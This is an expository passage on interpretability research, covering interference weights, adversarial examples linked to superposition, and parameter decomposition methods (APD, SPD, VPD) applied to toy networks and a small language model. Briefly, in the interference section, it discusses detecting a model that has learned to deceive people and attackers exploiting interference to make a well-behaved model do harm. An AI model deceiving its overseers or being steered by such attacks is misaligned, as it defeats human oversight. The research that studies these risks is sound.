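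Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining density to the basis. They don't expect any filter to do much better, because helpfulness directly measures what a better filter would try to estimate, and too many weights are helpful. The same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. For example, if 1,000 tokens can end a word, 2,000 can begin one, and the model has learned only that the second kind follows the first, connecting the tokens directly takes 2 million weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces the number of weights to 3,000.

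This explanation is plausible, but they haven't found a basis that makes the model sparse. They acknowledge that several of their transcoder features have more than one meaning and that the attention heads probably do too, so the basis could be improved. But some of the density may come from the language itself. A model that predicts the next token has to store many separate facts about which tokens follow which, and no change of basis will merge unrelated facts.

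Arora and colleagues found that scores learned for all the weights together did better than scores based on each weight separately, which suggests that filters can still be improved. But they tested this on a toy model with a known answer, and there may be less room for improvement in a language model.

### Removing a connection that the model cannot remove

Pruning normally means setting some of a network's parameters to zero. Virtual weights are products of parameters, and Turner and colleagues point out that removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model.

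In the three-feature network, placing the directions of features 1 and 2 at right angles would remove the −0.5 between them. But the best remaining place for feature 3 is then opposite the other two, 135 degrees from each, and its overlap with them grows from −0.5 to −0.71. Letting the outputs read along different directions from the features doesn't help either, because changing a single −0.5 in the table to 0 and keeping the other eight entries makes the three rows linearly independent. A product of matrices that passes through two dimensions can have at most two linearly independent rows.

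When ablation shows that a virtual weight is harmful, the model may have no way to remove it without making others worse, so the weight isn't necessarily a training mistake. The filtered table describes a larger network that the real one approximates, and the real one still uses the connections the table leaves out.

We also can't always recover the larger network by treating the small one as a sum of its parts. Olah and colleagues consider two features that a network has to multiply by 2. If the features point in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding the two ideal weights would give 4, so in this case the shared weight is more like their maximum than their sum. This matters for any method that tries to split weights into parts that add up to the original.

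### Whether interference can be ignored

Interference weights were the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to explaining single prompts, where they could ignore connections from inactive features. An explanation of the weights for all inputs can't exclude connections this way. Olah and colleagues propose ignoring interference when the goal is alignment, meaning that a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. Interference weights don't reduce the loss, so training would not have favored mechanisms built from them. If a model has learned to deceive people, for example, the mechanism should consist of connections that were useful in training.

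They call this claim quite likely, or at least right in direction, but they aren't fully convinced and ask for serious scrutiny. They also suggest that whether a whole model can be explained may depend on it.

The main reason for doubt is that interference weights are real connections that someone could exploit. An adversarial example is an input with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others, raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the first feature's reading, but raising all 200 by the same amount adds 1, as if the first feature were fully present. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that this interference stays small on natural inputs because few features are active together, but an attacker can choose combinations that never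 occur in natural data.

Toy models provide good evidence for this. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to extend the conclusion to real networks, where there are other convincing theories of the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced both, and the average interference between features fell by about half in the models they compared.

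Gorton and Lewis could test only one direction of the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in a real network, the image classifier ResNet18. Nobody can measure superposition directly there, so they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a stand-in. Versions of the classifier that were more resistant to attack had activations that were easier to reconstruct. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as ordinary images did. Both results fit the hypothesis, but activations can be easy to reconstruct for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be only one of several causes of the vulnerability.

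If they are right, whether one can ignore interference depends on the question. Someone studying what aims a model has learned may be able to leave it out, but someone checking whether an attacker could make a well-behaved model do harm can't. Harmful weights were weak in the one-layer transformer, but that is little reassurance against attackers, who don't have to use the ordinary text on which Turner and colleagues measured them.

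The second definition is risky even for questions about aims, because it classifies a weight by its average effect on a sample of data. A connection that matters only after a very rare phrase looks the same as one that never matters. In the one-layer transformer, about 16 million virtual weights had zero effectiveness over 537 million tokens of text, and a filter would remove these first. The first definition would keep the rare connection if an uncompressed model would also have learned it, but we would need to know the ideal weights to apply that definition to a real language model.

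## Splitting the weights into components

An analysis of the connections between features is only as good as the features, and even the one-layer transformer had too many useful connections for anyone to read. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's weights as a sum of simple parts, without using a dictionary of features. The parts are chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

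Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). W is the sum of two simpler matrices, A and B:

W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

A = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

B = (0, 1)(0.6, 0.8)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

A and B are each the outer product of two vectors, so they are rank-one matrices. For example, B takes the input's component along (0.6, 0.8) and outputs (0, 1) multiplied by that amount.

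Now suppose that every input is either (0.8, −0.6) or (0, 1). On (0.8, −0.6), A outputs (0.8, 0) and B outputs (0, 0), because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. On (0, 1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (0, 0.8). So on each input, only one of the two parts is needed to produce all of W's output.

Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, gives a different pair:

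S = [[0.8, 0.4], [0.8, 0.4]]

T = [[0.2, −0.4], [−0.2, 0.4]]

On (0.8, −0.6), S outputs (0.4, 0.4) and T outputs (0.4, −0.4). On (0, 1), S outputs (0.4, 0.4) and T outputs (−0.4, 0.4). Removing either part would make the output wrong on both inputs.

The reason for splitting W into A and B comes from the inputs the layer receives, not from W itself. If the inputs were (2, 1) and (1, −2), only S would be active on the first and only T on the second, while A and B would both be active on each.

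Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that singular value decomposition also can't produce more parts than the rank of the matrix. The matrix that squeezed three features into two dimensions has rank 2, so it would yield at most two parts, although the natural split has three, one for each feature's column. Parameter decomposition allows more parts than the rank, so it can separate computations on features in superposition.

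### Four requirements

A parameter component is a vector with one number for each weight in the network, so a single component can span several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues want a network's components to meet four requirements:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- They are minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- They are mechanistically faithful. On a given input, any set that includes the needed components gives the right output, whichever other components it also includes.
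- They are simple, meaning that each one involves as little computation as possible.

If components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as a single component. The minimality requirement rules out listing the network neuron by neuron, which Braun and colleagues consider accurate but needlessly long, with many neurons doing several unrelated jobs.

The requirements assume that a network doesn't use all of its parts on every input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network is using the fact. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that nobody could split a network this way if it used all of its parts on every input.

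### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It starts with a fixed number of components, θ₁ to θ_C, and trains them to minimise three losses:

faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and θ₁ + … + θ_C

minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ))

simplicity = Σ σᵖ

Here θ is the network's weights, f(x; θ) is its output on input x, and D measures the difference between two outputs. APD computes κ by using gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on x, then adding up the k components with the highest estimates. Training therefore pushes a few components to reproduce the output by themselves.

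The simplicity loss raises each singular value of the active components to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. Singular values are the strengths of the rank-one parts in a singular value decomposition. If p is 0.5, a matrix with one singular value of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while a matrix with two singular values of 0.5 adds 1.41. The loss therefore favours components of low rank that span few layers.

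Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they could work out in advance. One was the network that passes five features through two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present, so APD should find one component per column. It found all five, but only after a change to how it calculated contributions. The components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the directions were about as accurate and the components were 6.5% too short.

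A harder test used a layer of 50 neurons trained to compute x + max(0, x) separately for each of 100 inputs. With more functions than neurons, each function had to share its neurons with others. APD still found a component for each function. To check these components, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at a time. The output barely changed unless they removed components for active inputs, which raised the error sharply. Some components also included part of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

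These results show that components can span multiple neurons and layers. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because Braun and colleagues couldn't establish whether the 50-neuron network depends on sparse inputs, as computation in superposition does.

### A lookup table that passes the test

APD tests its components by removing all those outside the top k at once, never only some of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition that would pass this kind of test. It has a component for each training input that produces the right output on that input and is declared important only there. One more component, never declared important, makes the components sum to the network's weights.

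This is easy to do for W. Multiplying each output by the input that produced it gives two made-up components, M₁ for the input (0.8, −0.6) and M₂ for (0, 1). A third, R, makes up the difference:

M₁ = (0.8, 0)(0.8, −0.6)ᵀ = [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 0]]

M₂ = (0, 0.8)(0, 1)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 0.8]]

R = W − M₁ − M₂ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.6, 0]]

M₁ alone gives the right output on (0.8, −0.6), and M₂ alone gives the right output on (0, 1). All three components add up to W, so this decomposition has no faithfulness loss. Gradients would rank the right component highest on each input, so with k = 1 it has no minimality loss either. Its simplicity loss is lower than that of A and B, since M₁ and M₂ have singular values of 0.8 instead of 1. But anyone could construct M₁ and M₂ from a list of inputs and outputs without looking at the weights.

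Mechanistic faithfulness rules this out. On (0.8, −0.6), M₂ outputs (0, −0.48) and R outputs (0, 0.48). They cancel if both are present, and removing both leaves the output unchanged. But if only M₂ remains alongside M₁, the output becomes (0.8, −0.48), which is wrong, so M₂ and R are not really removable. B passes the same test because it outputs zero on this input, so keeping all, some or none of it makes no difference.

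The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the network needs one set of components for one input and another set for a second. If any combination of unneeded components can be removed, the two sets together must still give the right output on both inputs. A and B together are W, but M₁ and M₂ together fail on both inputs, so those two explanations can't be merged even though each looked perfect alone. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations this way, first for narrow behaviours such as closing brackets and eventually for a whole network.

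The requirement makes the explanation longer when two real mechanisms cancel. If one raises a logit by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Both therefore count as needed, which seems right because the network is running both.

Redundancy is harder to handle because the requirements, although they exclude lookup tables, don't guarantee a unique explanation. When either of two components is enough to produce the output, as with the interchangeable groups of neurons that Yavuz found, marking one as needed makes the other removable, and the requirements don't determine which to mark.

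### Random ablations

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three practical problems with APD. First, every component is as large as the whole network. Second, the user has to choose k, the number of active components, but nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model, and APD found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Third, APD relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were removed. For example, if an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the attention. A small change to its score has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but setting the score to 0 would cut that share to 50%.

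Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), followed in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the matrix itself has about 2.4 million. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into full components afterwards.

SPD replaces gradients and k with a causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input. It ranges from 0, for a subcomponent that one can remove by any amount, to 1, for one that has to stay intact. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict these values. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

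m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, it falls between 0.4 and 1.

The full loss has four terms:

loss = faithfulness + β₁ · reconstruction + β₂ · layerwise reconstruction + β₃ · Σ gᵖ

The β values set how much each term counts. The faithfulness term is the same as in APD, applied to each matrix. The reconstruction term measures how far the output with masked weights is from the original output. Masking every matrix at once makes this measurement noisy, so the layerwise version masks one at a time. The last term penalises high importance. Without it, the auxiliary networks could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

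On the input (0.8, −0.6), A needs an importance of 1 and B needs 0. The masked matrix is then A + rB, which outputs (0.8, 0) for every r. The importance penalty is therefore 1. The penalty is 2 with S and T, because both have to stay intact. It is 3 with the lookup table, because the output is right only if M₂ and R have equal masks, and random masks are almost never equal unless both importances are 1.

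The same penalty makes SPD less likely to split one mechanism into several copies. In a sparse autoencoder that penalised squared activations, a feature with an activation of 1 would add 1 to the penalty, but two identical features at 0.5 would add only 0.5 in total. In SPD, splitting a subcomponent in half doubles the penalty, because the network still needs both halves and each gets an importance of 1.

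SPD recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's toy models, and its components did not shrink. It also worked on two harder models that APD could not decompose in practice: a superposition network with an extra matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of the network that spreads its functions across layers. Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which subcomponents belonged together in all of these models, so the tests don't show whether anyone could group them correctly in a network with unknown mechanisms.

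Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed local loss landscape decomposition in 2025. Bushnaq and colleagues class it as a parameter decomposition method that isn't based on ablation.

### Adversarial ablations

Random masks can miss combinations of removals that change the output a lot. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change a token's logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.3. Removing exactly the 50 subcomponents that lower the logit would raise it by 5, but the probability of drawing such a mask at random is negligible.

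When Bushnaq and colleagues tried random masking on language models, they found that it left flaws of this kind. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because they had already used APD), therefore searches for the most damaging masks and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. VPD adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. It can't mask subcomponents with an importance of 1, so any damage comes from parts that are supposed not to matter.

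VPD has five losses. In the table below, W′(r) is the masked weights, s is a subcomponent's total importance gᵖ across all the tokens in a batch of text, and Δ is the part of a weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

| Loss | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′(r))) for the worst r found | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same, for random r | Mechanistic faithfulness |
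| Importance minimality | Sum of s, per token | Minimality |
| Frequency minimality | Sum of s · log₂(1 + s), per token | Simplicity |
| Leftover penalty | Average of Δ² | Adding up to the weights |

VPD treats Δ as an extra component with an importance of 0, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. Δ can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation. To prevent this, VPD uses the masks to test whether Δ can be removed, and the leftover penalty keeps Δ small.

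Frequency minimality was added because rank-one subcomponents weren't always simple. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. Importance minimality doesn't discourage this. It gives a subcomponent that matters on 8 tokens a penalty of 8, and splitting it into two that each matter on 4 of those tokens gives the same total. Frequency minimality encourages the split, because the penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, for the single subcomponent and only 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for the pair.

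Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced the small auxiliary networks with one transformer that reads activations from every layer and predicts all the importances at once. The dimensions they list imply that it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. Anyone can check its predictions by ablation, so the explanation doesn't depend on trusting it. But the method still uses a large network that nobody has interpreted to predict which parts of a smaller one are important.

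### How strict the adversary should be

A test with an unlimited adversary would reject decompositions that seem correct. When a network has many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could keep every circuit that interferes in one direction and remove the rest, like the 50 subcomponents in the example above. The output would change even though none of those circuits was doing anything useful.

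Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise a mask only if it does damage on many inputs. Interference varies between inputs, so a mask tuned to one input's interference should do little harm on others. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same mask values for every text in a batch. During training, they carry the adversary's values over between batches and update them only slightly each time. This takes less compute but is less principled. The adversary could get stuck on masks that no longer do much harm, so they evaluate with fresh masks.

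They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but they suggest considering the ablations someone would want to perform. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that a model needs only for biology and expect everything else to stay the same. That set of subcomponents is unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated input, and a chance match would affect only that input. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to combine thousands of explanations, because each combination is another set of ablations that has to work.

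Bushnaq and colleagues also accept that inactive circuits contribute slightly to computing the output. They think leaving these circuits out is usually worthwhile, because it makes an explanation much shorter and only a little less faithful.

### Description length

The case for such trades rests on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation of some data is the shortest one. In VPD, the description of what a network does on an input lists the subcomponents it needs and gives their contents.

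This also gives a reason for the form of the frequency penalty. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a rounding error in a subcomponent does damage every time the network uses that subcomponent. Subcomponents used more often therefore need more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often as another needs one more bit per number. Bushnaq and colleagues derive a logarithm from this argument, although they chose the formula largely because it worked in practice.

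They use description length again to group subcomponents into components. The cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is now the number of components, sᵢ is how often component i matters, rᵢ is its total rank, and α sets how much rank counts. With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. Take two subcomponents that each matter 100 times, always together. Named separately, they take 2,000 bits, and merging them saves about 1,000 of these without changing the cost of their rank. If they never matter together, merging saves almost nothing on names and adds 200α, because every use of one now brings in the other as well.

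The right grouping depends on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. Their algorithm also considers only whether subcomponents matter at the same position in a text, so it can miss a component whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key of an induction head.

A more basic problem is that a short description of the weights a network uses may not describe what it computes with them. On the input (1, 1), the XOR network uses the weights from x₁ and x₂ to h₂. A list of these weights leaves out the most important fact, that h₂ is positive only when both inputs are 1. This depends on how the two contributions combine inside the nonlinearity.

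In a real MLP layer, one subcomponent can feed thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response may depend on many other subcomponents. So two descriptions of equal length could differ greatly in how hard the computation is to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their losses are only proxies for simplicity and that nobody has a principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

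They have a reason to expect the interactions to be manageable. If one circuit finds the city that contains the Eiffel Tower and another in the same layer adds up months of the year, letting them affect each other's neurons would risk wrong answers, so training should keep unrelated circuits apart. As a rough check, they measured how often pairs of subcomponents make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong overlaps were within a component or involved a small group of subcomponents that overlap with almost all the others. But the measure doesn't show whether an overlap affects the model's output, and they call the evidence preliminary.

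### Whether circuits add up

All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms. Anthropic researchers once assumed the same about weights in superposition, but Olah and colleagues now doubt that this holds in general, and they name APD as a method that depends on it. In their example, described earlier, a single weight doubles two opposite features and is closer to the maximum of the two ideal weights than to their sum.

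The usual defence is that the network has only one mechanism here, which doubles whatever it receives, so decomposition would return one component that both features use. Splitting it by feature would introduce a distinction that isn't in the network, much as a sparse autoencoder does when it stores red squares and red circles separately. By the same reasoning, if a larger matrix applies one linear transformation to everything and nothing later treats the features differently, the transformation should stay whole, however many features there are.

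Olah and colleagues anticipate this answer and agree that it is tempting when features share a weight perfectly. They think it is less natural when features share only some of their weights. They regard their toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions as an example, though they find such cases hard to describe.

Theorists have built networks with more circuits than neurons in which the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights. One example that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits in these networks interfere because one circuit's weights respond to another's activations, but the weights still add up. So superposition doesn't by itself prevent a network's weights from being the sum of its circuits' weights. But these constructions show only that a network could work this way, and training may find solutions that no one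 has thought to build.

Suppose a network has three weights. One circuit needs them to be (2, 1, 0), another needs (0, 1, 2), and the two are never active together. The network can serve both circuits with their elementwise maximum, (2, 1, 2), but two components equal to the circuits would add up to (2, 2, 2). The components (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2) add up to the network's actual weights and can satisfy the requirements, with both circuits using the middle one. Parameter decomposition would then still give components with the correct sum, but they would be fragments that circuits share, and someone would have to work out which fragments make up each circuit.

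## What weight components show in a language model

Most of the evidence on whether such fragments mean anything in a real network comes from one small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about 67 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They then used VPD to decompose 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors.

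VPD started with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents and used 9,972 of them. The rest had an average importance below one millionth. At a typical token, the model needs about 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those in use. These counts vary widely between layers. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use and needs about 19 per token, while the last has 3,472 and needs 92.

Storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers for an attention matrix and 3,840 for an MLP matrix. The 205 that matter at one token therefore take at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the original 28 million. The decomposition reduces how much of the model someone has to consider at once, but it may not make the whole model any shorter to describe, because all 9,972 subcomponents together take between 15 and 38 million numbers.

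### How well the components reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss with different sets of subcomponents in place of the original weights:

| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones randomly ablated | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
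| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of training the original model had completed when its loss matched that of the model being tested. For example, a model using only the subcomponents with importance above 0 predicts text as well as the original did 11.8% of the way through training.

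The two measures give very different impressions. A loss of 2.94 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 19, which is close to the original's 1 in 15. But a model learns most of what it will ever learn early in training, and the last 18% of the compute lowered the loss by only about 0.01. A small increase in loss can therefore mean losing things that took a long time to learn.

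The only other published figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers about as much while replacing every layer, but in a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models were trained with about equal compute efficiency, which may not be true.

The table also shows that the loss is lower when the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant are randomly weakened (2.84) than when they are removed (2.94), so they still contribute something to the predictions. Random ablation leaves a subcomponent with an importance of 0 at half strength on average.

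### Searching for damaging ablations

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the adversary on the finished decomposition, using a batch of 128 texts. The damage depends on how long it searches for harmful masks:

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary makes the predictions much worse than this, even though it alters only subcomponents that are supposed not to matter.

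After 20 steps, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust at that point, but not at all robust after 160 steps. They don't aim for complete robustness, but they think a much higher level is achievable. They are unsure whether the current level is enough to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model.

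### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with ordinary transcoders, which have one for each layer, and with cross-layer transcoders, by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the increase in loss. There is no obvious way to compare sparsity across these methods, because a cross-layer feature can write to several layers, while VPD splits each MLP layer into two matrices with separate subcomponents. They therefore counted active units per matrix, active units per reconstructed layer, and active parameters. By all three counts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders of the same sparsity did.

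They acknowledge that this test arguably favours VPD, which learns to preserve the model's final predictions. The transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's output, as transcoders usually do. For a fairer comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They trained some on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, then tested both under both conditions. The table gives the increase in loss for the ordinary transcoders:

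| | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders work under the conditions they were trained for, and the best of them outperform it. The transcoders fail badly under the other condition. An increase of 3 in the loss means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 20.

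A transcoder that copied its layer exactly would do equally well on both tests. These transcoders seem instead to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which helps the predictions but isn't what the original layers do. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, increasing the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together. These results therefore show that VPD behaves consistently, but they don't show that it always gives a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy.

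Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability using intruder detection. A language model reads several passages on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Subcomponents scored about as well as features of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than features of transcoders trained on the final predictions.

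However, VPD scored much worse when importance values below 0.1 were included. Ignoring those values is reasonable, because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But intruder detection measures only whether the passages resemble one another, so a subcomponent could score well without anyone knowing what it does in them.

### Feature splitting and repeated runs

When researchers give a transcoder or sparse autoencoder a larger dictionary, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. A feature for opening brackets might become separate features for brackets in code, mathematics and ordinary prose. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so researchers can learn little about the model by counting features.

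VPD's masks should prevent splitting for the same reason they rule out a lookup table. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Every run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents in use and about the same sparsity and accuracy. (This count uses a different definition of "in use" from the one that gave 9,972.) By contrast, transcoders used nearly all their features whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

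Bushnaq and colleagues also matched units between small and large dictionaries, counting two units as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller ordinary transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times with different random starting values, they found the closest match for each subcomponent and averaged the similarities:

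| Units compared | Average similarity of closest matches |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Ordinary transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

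VPD's read and write directions had similarities of only 0.13 before training, so training does make them more similar across runs. But transcoders trained in the usual way are far more similar across runs. A subcomponent without one close match can't have two, so VPD's splitting figure could stay low even if it did split mechanisms. The stable number of subcomponents is better evidence that it doesn't.

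Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful decompositions, since neural networks have so many equivalent solutions. They prefer a faithful decomposition to a repeatable one. That preference makes sense, but we would also expect low agreement between runs if each had found only some of the right parts. Without known mechanisms to check against, we can't tell from these similarities which explanation is correct.

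### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although several heads may carry out a computation together. VPD treats each attention matrix as a whole, so a subcomponent can span more than one head. In the model's second layer, VPD found 15 subcomponents in use in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix. Most of them have weights in every head.

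Bushnaq and colleagues write an attention score as a sum over all 720 pairs of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent:

score = Σ (x·v_q) (u_q·R(τ)u_k) (y·v_k)

Here x and y are the normalised residual stream at the receiving and source positions, v is the direction that a subcomponent reads, and u is the part of that subcomponent's output that belongs to the head. R(τ) is the rotation for tokens τ positions apart. The middle factor comes entirely from the weights, while the other two depend on the text.

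Suppose x·v_q is 2, y·v_k is 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 for the previous token but only 0.1 for a token ten positions back. The pair adds 3 to the previous token's score and 0.6 to the more distant token's. After softmax, if everything else is equal, the previous token gets about 11 times as much attention as the distant one.

One pair in the second layer works much like this. Its query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent at 99.8%, so the pair is almost always in use. The middle factor is large for nearby tokens and small or negative for distant ones. This pattern is strongest in the head that gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but it also appears in other heads.

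Ablation supports the idea that this pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the layer's query subcomponents, only the one in this pair caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed that attention from every head where it had been moderate or strong. Someone studying the heads separately would have found several versions of the same behaviour without seeing their common source.

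Using several heads may let the model copy more information than one head could. The heads read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random parts would, which suggests that the heads copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which is important at 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair draws attention to the most recent boundaries in the text. Most heads attend to boundaries a short distance back, but one can attend to boundaries much further back. The position of the last bracket or line break could help the model close brackets and continue lists, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use this information.

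A third example shows why a subcomponent can respond strongly without being important. One query subcomponent responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is a problem" but not "she is". This is because a query affects attention only if it matches a key, and the keys that match this one respond to "it", "there" and "here". This mechanism is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The subcomponent operates mainly in one head and less in another, so not every behaviour is spread across the whole layer.

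### From "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to follow a computation through all four layers. Each point is a subcomponent at a particular position in a prompt, and each line represents an estimate of how strongly one subcomponent directly influences another. They calculate this estimate by multiplying the source's activation by its importance and by the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source. They block gradients through all other subcomponents to exclude indirect influence.

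In the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Most prompts involve hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues calculated new importance values for this one prediction. They required the prediction to persist under random and adversarial ablations, and 150 subcomponents remained.

The two strongest routes through the graph are easy to understand. One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to female names and words about women, among other things. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost" and raises the probability of "her". Ablating the last subcomponent on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", detects a verb and, through the third MLP layer, makes an object pronoun more likely.

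If the prediction only has to survive when everything outside the graph is removed, without random or adversarial ablations, just six subcomponents remain. They closely match these two routes. It would be tempting to conclude that they explain the prediction, but the probability of "her" under different tests shows otherwise:

| Graph | Everything else removed | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
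|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

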